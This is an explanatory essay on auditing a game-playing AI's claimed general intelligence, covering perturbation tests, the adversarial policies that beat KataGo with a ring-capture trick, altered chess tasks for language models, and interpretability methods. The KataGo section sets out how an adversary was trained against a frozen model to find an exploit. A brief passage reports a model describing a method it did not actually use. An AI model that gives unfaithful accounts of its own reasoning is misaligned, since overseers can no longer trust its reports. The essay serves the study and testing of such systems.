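A wholly new game tests whether E can learn, but it reveals less about why E plays its home game well. The company credits E's wins to a "reasoning core". The auditor can examine this claim with a perturbation test, which changes one feature of a game that E already plays well.

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen alone. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball up behind the wall. It could have played this well without any idea of a paddle, a ball or a wall, just by learning which button goes with which picture, because the paddle was at the same height in every game it had practised. Raising the paddle by a few pixels tests for this. The change should hardly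 affect a player that has the idea of a paddle, but one that relies on familiar pictures may play badly.

So if a system has the concept it seems to use, and a change leaves that concept intact, the change should do little harm. When play collapses, either the system lacked the concept or the change did harm that the auditor didn't intend. The controls are there to rule out the second explanation:

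- A group of people practises the original game and then faces the same change. Some of them should carry on with the original instead, so that the auditor can separate the effect of the change from the effect of extra practice.
- A simple question checks that the system has taken in the new rule at all.
- The auditor picks several changes before seeing any results, because almost any system will fail on some change if the tester keeps looking.

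As with new games, a pass counts for less if E's makers could guess the changes and train E on them.

### Breakout and other Atari games

An early experiment of this kind came from the company Vicarious. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on ordinary Breakout with A3C, a leading learning method of the time, and tested them on altered versions without further training. One version raised the paddle a few pixels. Another put a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third replaced the bricks with a single group that jumped to a new place after each hit. A fourth had no bricks and three balls to keep in the air.

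The team compared A3C with its own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect (such as what happens when a ball meets a brick) and plans backwards from a reward. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of a picture, so the team also gave one version of A3C extra information about the objects.

| Average score | A3C, picture only | A3C with object information | Schema Network |
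|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Breakout | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Jumping target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network's scores on the first two variations are what you would expect from a system that has learned how the ball and paddle behave. The evidence against A3C is weaker than it looks, because the missing entries in the first row make it impossible to tell how much the changes lowered its scores. Its agents had also trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at 60 frames a second, so they may not have been good at ordinary Breakout either. The team said that humans have no trouble with such variations but did not test any.

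*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of altered Atari games. Agents trained on the originals with PPO, a standard method, scored lower on every variation tested, while human scores rose on all but one. The games' source code is not public, so *HackAtari* changes them by overwriting values in the console's memory during play.

In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can return the ball by watching its opponent. Earlier research had found that agents do this. The researchers changed Pong so that the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, which makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped the cars.

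The fullest comparison with people is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). About 130 volunteers each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 for a recorded score, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more.

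The paper's title claims too much. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games because most agents did badly on the variations and they expected people to do well, so the comparison shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. The agents also did worse on a wider set of about thirty variations, which had no human comparison. The volunteers always played the variation last, so part of their improvement may be practice. The agents also could not learn during the test, whereas a person who meets a motionless opponent can spend fifteen minutes getting used to it. This difference fairly counts against a claim of general intelligence, but it means the result is partly about learning, not only about concepts.

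Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels unsurprisingly coped with changes of colour, but most still did badly when the objects' behaviour changed.

### An opponent built to beat KataGo

An auditor can keep the rules the same and change the opponent. A program that learns from self-play mostly faces opponents that play as it does, so an opponent with an unusual style leads it into positions it has rarely seen. The best-known test of this kind involved KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

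Go players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill one at a time. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. Their method differed from self-play in a few ways:

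1. The adversary started from random play and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network. The researchers did not let it inspect the network's weights.
3. A beginner would have lost every game to the full program, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo. When the adversary was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

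The first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that the game ended while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After a rule was added that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the repaired program found a more interesting weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

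This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, meaning KataGo's search examined about that many positions before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than any human. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

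The adversary is still a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, so it did not win by training more than its opponent.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A public match like E's would have been very unlikely to reveal it.

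### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new version, even when that version searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

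Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after another year of training, along with two others. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary each trained against the other's latest version. The third was a new Go program of roughly professional strength, built with a transformer, a different network design, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They trained a new adversary against each of the three. With the defending program at 65,536 visits, the new adversaries won 56%, 42% and 78% of their games respectively, all with some version of the ring.

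The repairs partly worked. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had already faced, and one new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversary using it won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search.

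### Does KataGo have the concept of a living group?

The definition of a living group applies to rings as well as other shapes. A novice who knows the definition can count the empty points next to a ring, notice that few are left, and add a stone to save it.

KataGo's network can tell living groups from dead ones, and for the shapes that come up in strong play it does this better than any professional. Its failure on the ring suggests that it uses a substitute for the concept, one that gives the right answer on familiar shapes but can be wrong on others. David Wu guessed that the network judges groups by a local method that fails on larger ones. For example, a method that passes information from each stone to its neighbours could go around a ring and count the same safe points twice. The transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that KataGo's network design is the cause, though a transformer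 could also learn a local shortcut.

After the repairs, a defence against one ring still failed against the next. The rings differed in size or in the arrangement of the stones inside them, but human players find these differences slight and the new rings no harder to deal with. The differences would hardly have mattered if training on rings had taught the network what makes a group alive, so this failure is the best evidence that it learned a substitute.

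The answer is different for KataGo as a whole. Its search applies the exact rules of capture that its programmers supplied, so with enough search it would eventually judge any ring correctly. The concept seems to be missing from the network that decides where to search. If E's company says that its "reasoning core" grasps the game, the auditor should ask which part of the system the company means.

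Nobody has tested a human champion the way the adversary tested KataGo, by playing against a frozen copy for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics chip. If researchers could do that, they might find an equally embarrassing trick. This is a good reason not to call KataGo weak at Go, since its results against normal opponents stand. It is a weaker defence of the claim that KataGo is generally intelligent, because KataGo plays no better after a thousand games against the adversary, whereas a human champion who had lost to the ring a few times would ask what was going on.

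### Altered chess for language models

An auditor can simply tell a language model that a rule has changed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 kinds of task, including chess and the card game SET. In the chess task, the model judged whether the first four moves of a game were legal, first under the normal rules and then with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places. The moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 are legal in ordinary chess but not after the swap, because the white knights start on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3 in one move. A model that recites familiar openings will wrongly judge these moves legal.

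To check comprehension, the researchers also asked the models where the knights and bishops started. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, usually passed such checks but did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. Still, the models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, and those that were good at a normal task tended to be good at its altered version. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that a single model can both reason and recite.

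Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested newer models. They left the rules alone and changed the positions, using 500 of each of these types:

- familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- unusual positions, which they reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side
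- scrambled positions, with the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares

The rules about how pieces move are the same in all of them, so the share of illegal moves is the most informative result.

| Illegal moves | Familiar | Unusual | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 also made illegal moves in at least 70% of the scrambled positions. The researchers had capped the length of Opus's answers, and 200 of its 500 answers on scrambled positions hit the cap. Opus made illegal moves in 54% of the other 300.

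These figures come from each model's lowest reasoning setting. Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. They scored every move by how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as the maximum loss of 1,000. At that setting, GPT-5's average loss was 12 on familiar positions and 299 on scrambled boards, so at most 30% of its moves on scrambled boards were illegal.

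The researchers emphasise that reasoning closed a smaller share of the gap on scrambled boards than on familiar ones, and that each unit of reasoning helped less there. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. But a model that goes from at least 70% illegal moves to at most 30% when it has room to think seems to know the rules and to need time to apply them. An average loss of about three pawns a move is still terrible chess. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, may do much better.

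Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár trained a much smaller transformer on chess alone and found that it consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training data. Leela Chess Zero, the conventional engine that Pleiss's team used for comparison, also made no illegal moves, but its software considers only legal moves, so this doesn't show that its network learned the rules.

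The same dispute has come up outside games. Critics found that language models fail at letter puzzles when the alphabet is scrambled. In response, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) presented evidence that the models can solve these puzzles too.

### Experts on scrambled boards

Human experts also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 of roughly 24 pieces correctly, a strong amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master's advantage almost disappeared. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions.

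A human master also lost most of his edge on a scrambled board, so the same loss in an engine does not by itself show that the engine is narrow. However, the experiment measured memory, not play. The master still knew how a bishop moves, and he could presumably still have beaten the beginner from a random position. Much of a chess player's strength survives a milder scramble. The first two official world titles in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, went to the elite grandmasters Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura.

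These findings suggest that the auditor should compare the altered scores with ordinary players' scores as well as the system's own earlier ones. Experts fall to the level of beginners when their patterns stop working, but a fall below that level is harder to excuse. Pleiss's team had no human group, so it could not make this comparison, though it argues that people can find legal moves in any position.

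### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person manages to do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines often neglect this distinction. A machine may fail, he argued, because of limits on its input or output. He recommended giving people and machines similar handicaps before comparing them.

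By that standard, the scrambled chess test is hard on the models. They received each position as a single line of letters and digits, and at the lowest reasoning setting they had to answer almost at once. A good club player under the same conditions would also make illegal moves, though perhaps not in half of the positions. Wu and colleagues likewise suspect that people would do worse on their altered tasks under time pressure, but would recover given enough time.

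The auditor can test this excuse by relaxing the limit and seeing whether the gap closes. In Wu's tasks, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in ordinary base 10, but only 60% of the time in base 8 and 39% in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 99.9% in base 8 and 88% in base 9, so the examples fixed nearly all of the failure in base 8 and much of it in base 9. KataGo's weakness was much harder to fix, since about 2,400 times as much search only cut the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%.

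### What would still count against E

Suppose the auditor changes how one piece moves in the game E plays well. Club players and two possible versions of E then play against a conventional search program, which an engineer has adapted to the new rule. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of games won | Old rule | New rule, first 20 games | New rule, after 50 practice games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club players | 50% | 40% | 50% |
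| E, first version | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| E, second version | 95% | 5% | 10% |

The first version loses nearly all of its advantage over the club players, much as Chase and Simon's master did, and then wins most of it back. That result is compatible with general intelligence. The second version falls far below people it used to beat easily and stays there after the same practice. Suppose it can also state the new rule correctly, has all the time it needs and a clear view of the board, and fails in the same way on several other changes that people adapt to easily. Then its skill depended on the exact game its makers gave it, and the generality claim is in serious doubt.

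The company may reply that its engineers could retrain the second version on the new rule overnight. This is probably true, but it supports only the technique claim.

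## Looking for planning and concepts inside neural networks

When E passes a perturbation test, the auditor still does not know how its network chose the moves. With white-box access, the auditor can investigate this by studying the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes to get from a position to a move. Researchers developed many of the methods for this on game-playing networks, because the rules of a game make it easy to check whether an interpretation is right.

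### Probe, control and intervention

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether E's network represents danger to its own king. The work has three stages:

1. **Probe.** The auditor labels thousands of positions "danger" or "safe" and records the network's activity for each one. A probe is a small model that learns to predict the label from the activity alone. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.
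2. **Control.** The auditor trains an identical probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random, or on the raw position. If this probe does just as well, the first result says nothing about what E learned, because the probe may be working out the danger for itself.
3. **Intervention.** The auditor changes the activity until the probe gives the opposite reading, leaves the position on the board alone, and sees whether E's move changes as predicted.

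As a toy case, take a network with three internal numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a probe that computes 2*a* − *b* − 1. A positive result means danger. In one safe position the activity is (0.5, 1, 3), so the probe gives −1. The auditor now adds a multiple γ of the probe's weights *w* to the activity *h*:

$$h' = h + \gamma w$$

With *w* = (2, −1, 0) and γ = 0.5, the activity becomes (1.5, 0.5, 3) and the probe gives 1.5, which means danger. If E now defends a king that nobody is attacking, its network uses the information the probe found. If E's move doesn't change, the information was present but had no effect on the move.

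The auditor needs the third stage because a network can compute something that never influences its output. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with danger, such as the queens still being on the board.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and the network may then play badly for reasons unrelated to the plan or concept being tested. Careful researchers therefore predict which new move the intervention should cause before they make it, and compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

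### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known probing study of a chess program, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), used only the first two stages. It looked for human chess concepts in a network that had learned entirely from self-play. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as king safety and piece mobility, and 116 that the researchers added, such as whether a position contains a fork (one piece attacking two others at once).

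The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others. Each layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers, and the training method penalised a probe for using many of them, which limited how much the probe could compute itself. One control used the raw position in place of the network's numbers, and another used random numbers in place of a concept.

McGrath and colleagues scored the probes with *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, *r*² was very low early in training. After 64,000 training steps, it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately in later layers. They concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead,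 before AlphaZero's search program runs. The probes never detected several concepts about pawns, which may be partly because the probes were penalized for using many numbers.

In 12 positions, the probe predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish's evaluation function gave, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search handles them separately. These errors showed that the probe had picked up information in AlphaZero's network that was missing from the score it was meant to predict.

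McGrath and colleagues emphasise that this evidence is correlational. They considered intervening, but changing the position usually alters several concepts at once, and changing the network's activity risks producing nonsense.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought to label. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They searched for directions in the network's activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero's search selected from the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system choose better moves and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

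They also checked that directions like these can affect play. When they pushed the network's activity towards the direction for a familiar strategic theme, the network solved more of the puzzles grouped under that theme.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and went on to a second set that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it.

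| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3. The seemingly pointless detour draws Black's pawn forward and weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

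The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles a stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The group would then have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player would have improved by one puzzle. Nobody attempted the second set without studying the analysis first, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles or from getting used to the format. Still, the results suggest that the network and its search contain chess ideas that strong players can learn and apply to positions they haven't seen. A similar result for E would be good evidence that it does more than store positions.

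### The board inside a model of Othello moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out all three stages in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any line of enemy discs that they trap between two of their own. The model learned to predict a legal next move from sequences of moves such as "A4", without being given a board or the rules.

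One version learned from games of random legal moves, which contained no strategy to learn. It almost always predicted legal moves. Li's team then trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained copy.

The team changed the model's activity so that the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square, but did not change the list of moves. If the model uses its internal board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model cannot have been recalling games from its training data.

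Li's team found that linear probes got about a fifth of squares wrong, while probes that could combine the numbers in more complicated ways succeeded. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white, so a disc that keeps its color switches labels after each turn. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked very well. An auditor who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model had no simple internal board, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

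Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They concluded that all seven learned both the game and the layout of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers the interventions strong evidence that the original model computes and uses a representation of the board. It also notes that the probe is the researcher's tool and plays no part in the model's own processing.

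### Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

A network can represent the current position without planning ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for representations of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. The researchers switched off the search program and studied the network alone, which still rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine one square at a time.

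The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the network's activity for h4 should affect its choice of the first move, even though no piece moves to h4 until White's second move.

The team tested this with a technique called activation patching:

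1. They run the network on the puzzle.
2. They change one small detail of the position, so that Leela prefers a different move but the weaker network hardly reacts. They run the network on this version too.
3. They go back to the original puzzle and replace the activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered version.
4. They let the remaining layers finish and measure how far the probability of the correct move has fallen.

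In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle, the equivalent cut was only from 50% to about 37%.

They also traced one route the information takes. An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between squares, and one head often passed it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The team switched off that single connection, out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as cutting a 50% probability to 18%. A probe predicted the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on an untrained copy.

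The results from the patching, the severed connection and the probe agree, which makes this one of the stronger findings in the field. It applies to hard tactical puzzles that the team chose because they seemed to require looking ahead. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square White has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The team did not work out the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares alternative lines.

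Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the Leela Chess Zero policy network considers more than one line of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found that this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's middle layers favour the right move but its final output is a different one. The look-ahead can work normally and still be outweighed by the network's general habits about what a good move looks like, which the paper's subtitle calls "learned priors". If E's company demonstrates a planner inside E, the auditor should also ask how often the planner determines the move.

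### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent has no built-in search or model of what its moves will do, so any planning must have come from training.

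Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, judges them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the agent would represent its plan with two sets of labels, one marking whether it will push a box off each square and in which direction, and the other marking its own route. Linear probes with only 160 parameters could decode both sets from the agent's activity far better than probes given only the board.

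When the team drew the labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The team also made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games. As it waited, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

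For the intervention, the team built levels with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short route. The team added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Where the team intervened | Agent's route: probe's direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe's direction | Box's route: random direction |
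|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Layer 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Layer 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route. The 56% in the first layer is therefore fairly weak evidence. The results for the agent's own route are convincing. The evidence that the agent judges its plans is weaker, since it is mostly examples in which the agent planned a bad route and then a better one.

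The agent generalized somewhat within Sokoban, sometimes planning sensibly in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, neither of which it had seen in training. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a similar agent that played a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

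### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Researchers found structure inside networks that performed well at Othello and Sokoban. Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for cases where a model performs well without such structure. To test whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives it a new task that depends on the same law.

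Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests a model without access to its internal activity. The researchers first state the structure the model ought to have learned, such as the state of an Othello board. They create many small data sets that are consistent with this structure, adapt the model to each, and study how it extends them to new cases. A model that has learned the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and should be able to treat them differently if they don't.

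In the most striking test, the team trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravity determines the orbits, so the team adapted the model to predict the force acting on a planet. The forces it predicted were badly wrong. The formula that best described them differed from Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

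The same group found that models trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense, because training rewarded only predicting legal moves. It also fits with Li's result, since a model can contain a readable representation of the board and use it to choose legal moves without relying on the whole board when it learns something else.

Some researchers go further and argue that such networks are mostly large collections of local rules of thumb. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached this conclusion about arithmetic in language models. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and that together usually produce the right answer. In Othello, a local rule might connect a move just played on one square with a legal move on a neighbouring one. *Verification of the Implicit World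 Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the Othello model's internal board as fragmented and argues that probes can make such a model look sounder than it is. It proposes testing with adversarial sequences, which are moves chosen to cause an error, as the adversary did with KataGo.

The two views are largely compatible. A network could work out an accurate board using hundreds of local rules, and Leela could look ahead in some positions and use rules of thumb in others. The views differ on unfamiliar positions, where rules of thumb are more likely to fail than a general procedure. An auditor can therefore learn more by repeating the interventions on strange positions than by adding probes on ordinary ones.

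### Language models, their notes and their activity

A language model that plays a game also produces text about it, which is another kind of evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what models say with their internal activity in simple, repeated two-player games. Internal probes, trained on data from 4,000 games, estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's activity, while "verbal probes" ask the model what it thinks that strategy is. The paper's subtitle attributes the models' difficulties to "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions". An auditor who only asked E to explain itself could not tell which of these links had failed.

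Interventions are harder in games with several players because one altered move changes everything the players see afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore removes a piece of information from the model's activity and lets the game continue, instead of checking only the next move.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the carry-the-1 method taught in school.

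This matters for the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote in its own shorthand while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. An example from ARC Prize begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". It records the level, the direction a rotating part is pointing, and the lengths of the game's mechanisms. Astra also noted which control produced which effect. ARC Prize called these notes symbolic world models and said they were the most precise it had seen from any system.

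The notes and Astra's private reasoning are both written text. A probe would examine the internal activity underlying them, but OpenAI has not given outsiders the access they would need for that. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the notes as vindication of his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that little is known about how the system works.

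An auditor can still run one intervention without seeing inside Astra. With the Standard harness, which discards the private reasoning, the auditor could change a mechanism's length in the notes from 1 to 2 and see whether Astra's next moves fit the new length. If they do, the notes guide its play. If Astra ignores the change, it may be relying on something else, or it may have looked at the screen and noticed the error. Telling these two explanations apart requires a game in which the length isn't on the screen at the time.

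Even if the notes guide its play, they model a particular kind of world. ARC Prize points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so a short list of exact rules can describe one completely. Few real situations can be described that way.

### From a mechanism to a range of tasks

Suppose E's company lets researchers inspect the reasoning core. Probes can read E's next five moves, but probes on an untrained copy cannot, and when the researchers alter the planned moves, E plays the altered ones. This would be good evidence that E works out its moves in advance, at least in the positions tested. If nobody had programmed a search into E, the company could also say that E learned to do this.

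None of this evidence shows how many tasks the planner can serve. Deep Blue had an excellent planner that anyone with the code could read, but it could only play chess. The neural networks also learned to plan with the objects and moves of one game each, though planning itself may be a general idea. The Sokoban agent's plan is a set of arrows on an 8 by 8 grid of boxes and walls. Leela's network can output only chess moves, and 78 of its 360 attention heads follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks.

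A few experiments have begun to test whether one internal mechanism serves several tasks. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains single transformers on more than one variant of Othello. A probe on ordinary Othello found a direction representing the board, and that direction could also steer the model's predictions in a variant with a different rule, about as well as the direction from the variant's own probe. The model therefore seems to use much of the same mechanism for both. The result is narrow because the games are closely related and the model had trained on both.

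The auditor could do something similar with E by disabling the planner and measuring the damage on several tasks. The numbers here are invented:

| Share of tasks E completes | Home game | Unfamiliar strategy game | Planning a delivery route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner working | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Planner disabled, if it serves only the home game | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Planner disabled, if it serves all three | 40% | 20% | 20% |

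The auditor should also disable a different part of the network of the same size, because damage anywhere may make E worse at everything. The last row would support the company's claim that the reasoning core is responsible for E's wider abilities, but only because E managed half of the unfamiliar tasks with the planner working. If E had failed them all, the researchers would have found only a planner for one game.

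## Combined scores, expert verdicts and the AGI claims of 2025 and 2026

After these tests, an auditor might have fifty separate results about E, but the company might want a yes or no. Psychologists had a similar problem with human test scores more than a century ago, and some AI researchers have borrowed their solution.

### One number from many tests

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, underlies all the scores. Factor analysis is the family of statistical methods used to look for such quantities. Here is an invented case with four language models, three tests marked out of 100, and E.

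| System | Arithmetic | History | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 10 | −1.5 |
| Model B | 40 | 30 | 30 | −0.9 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Model D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 2.1 |
| E | No answers | No answers | No answers | ? |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis:

1. The analyst converts each model's score into its distance from the average on that test, in standard deviations, so that easy and hard tests count alike.
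2. The next step is to correlate the tests in pairs. A correlation of 1 means that two tests move exactly in step, and 0 means that they have nothing to do with each other. Arithmetic correlates with history at 0.85 and with coding at 0.84, while history and coding correlate at 0.59.
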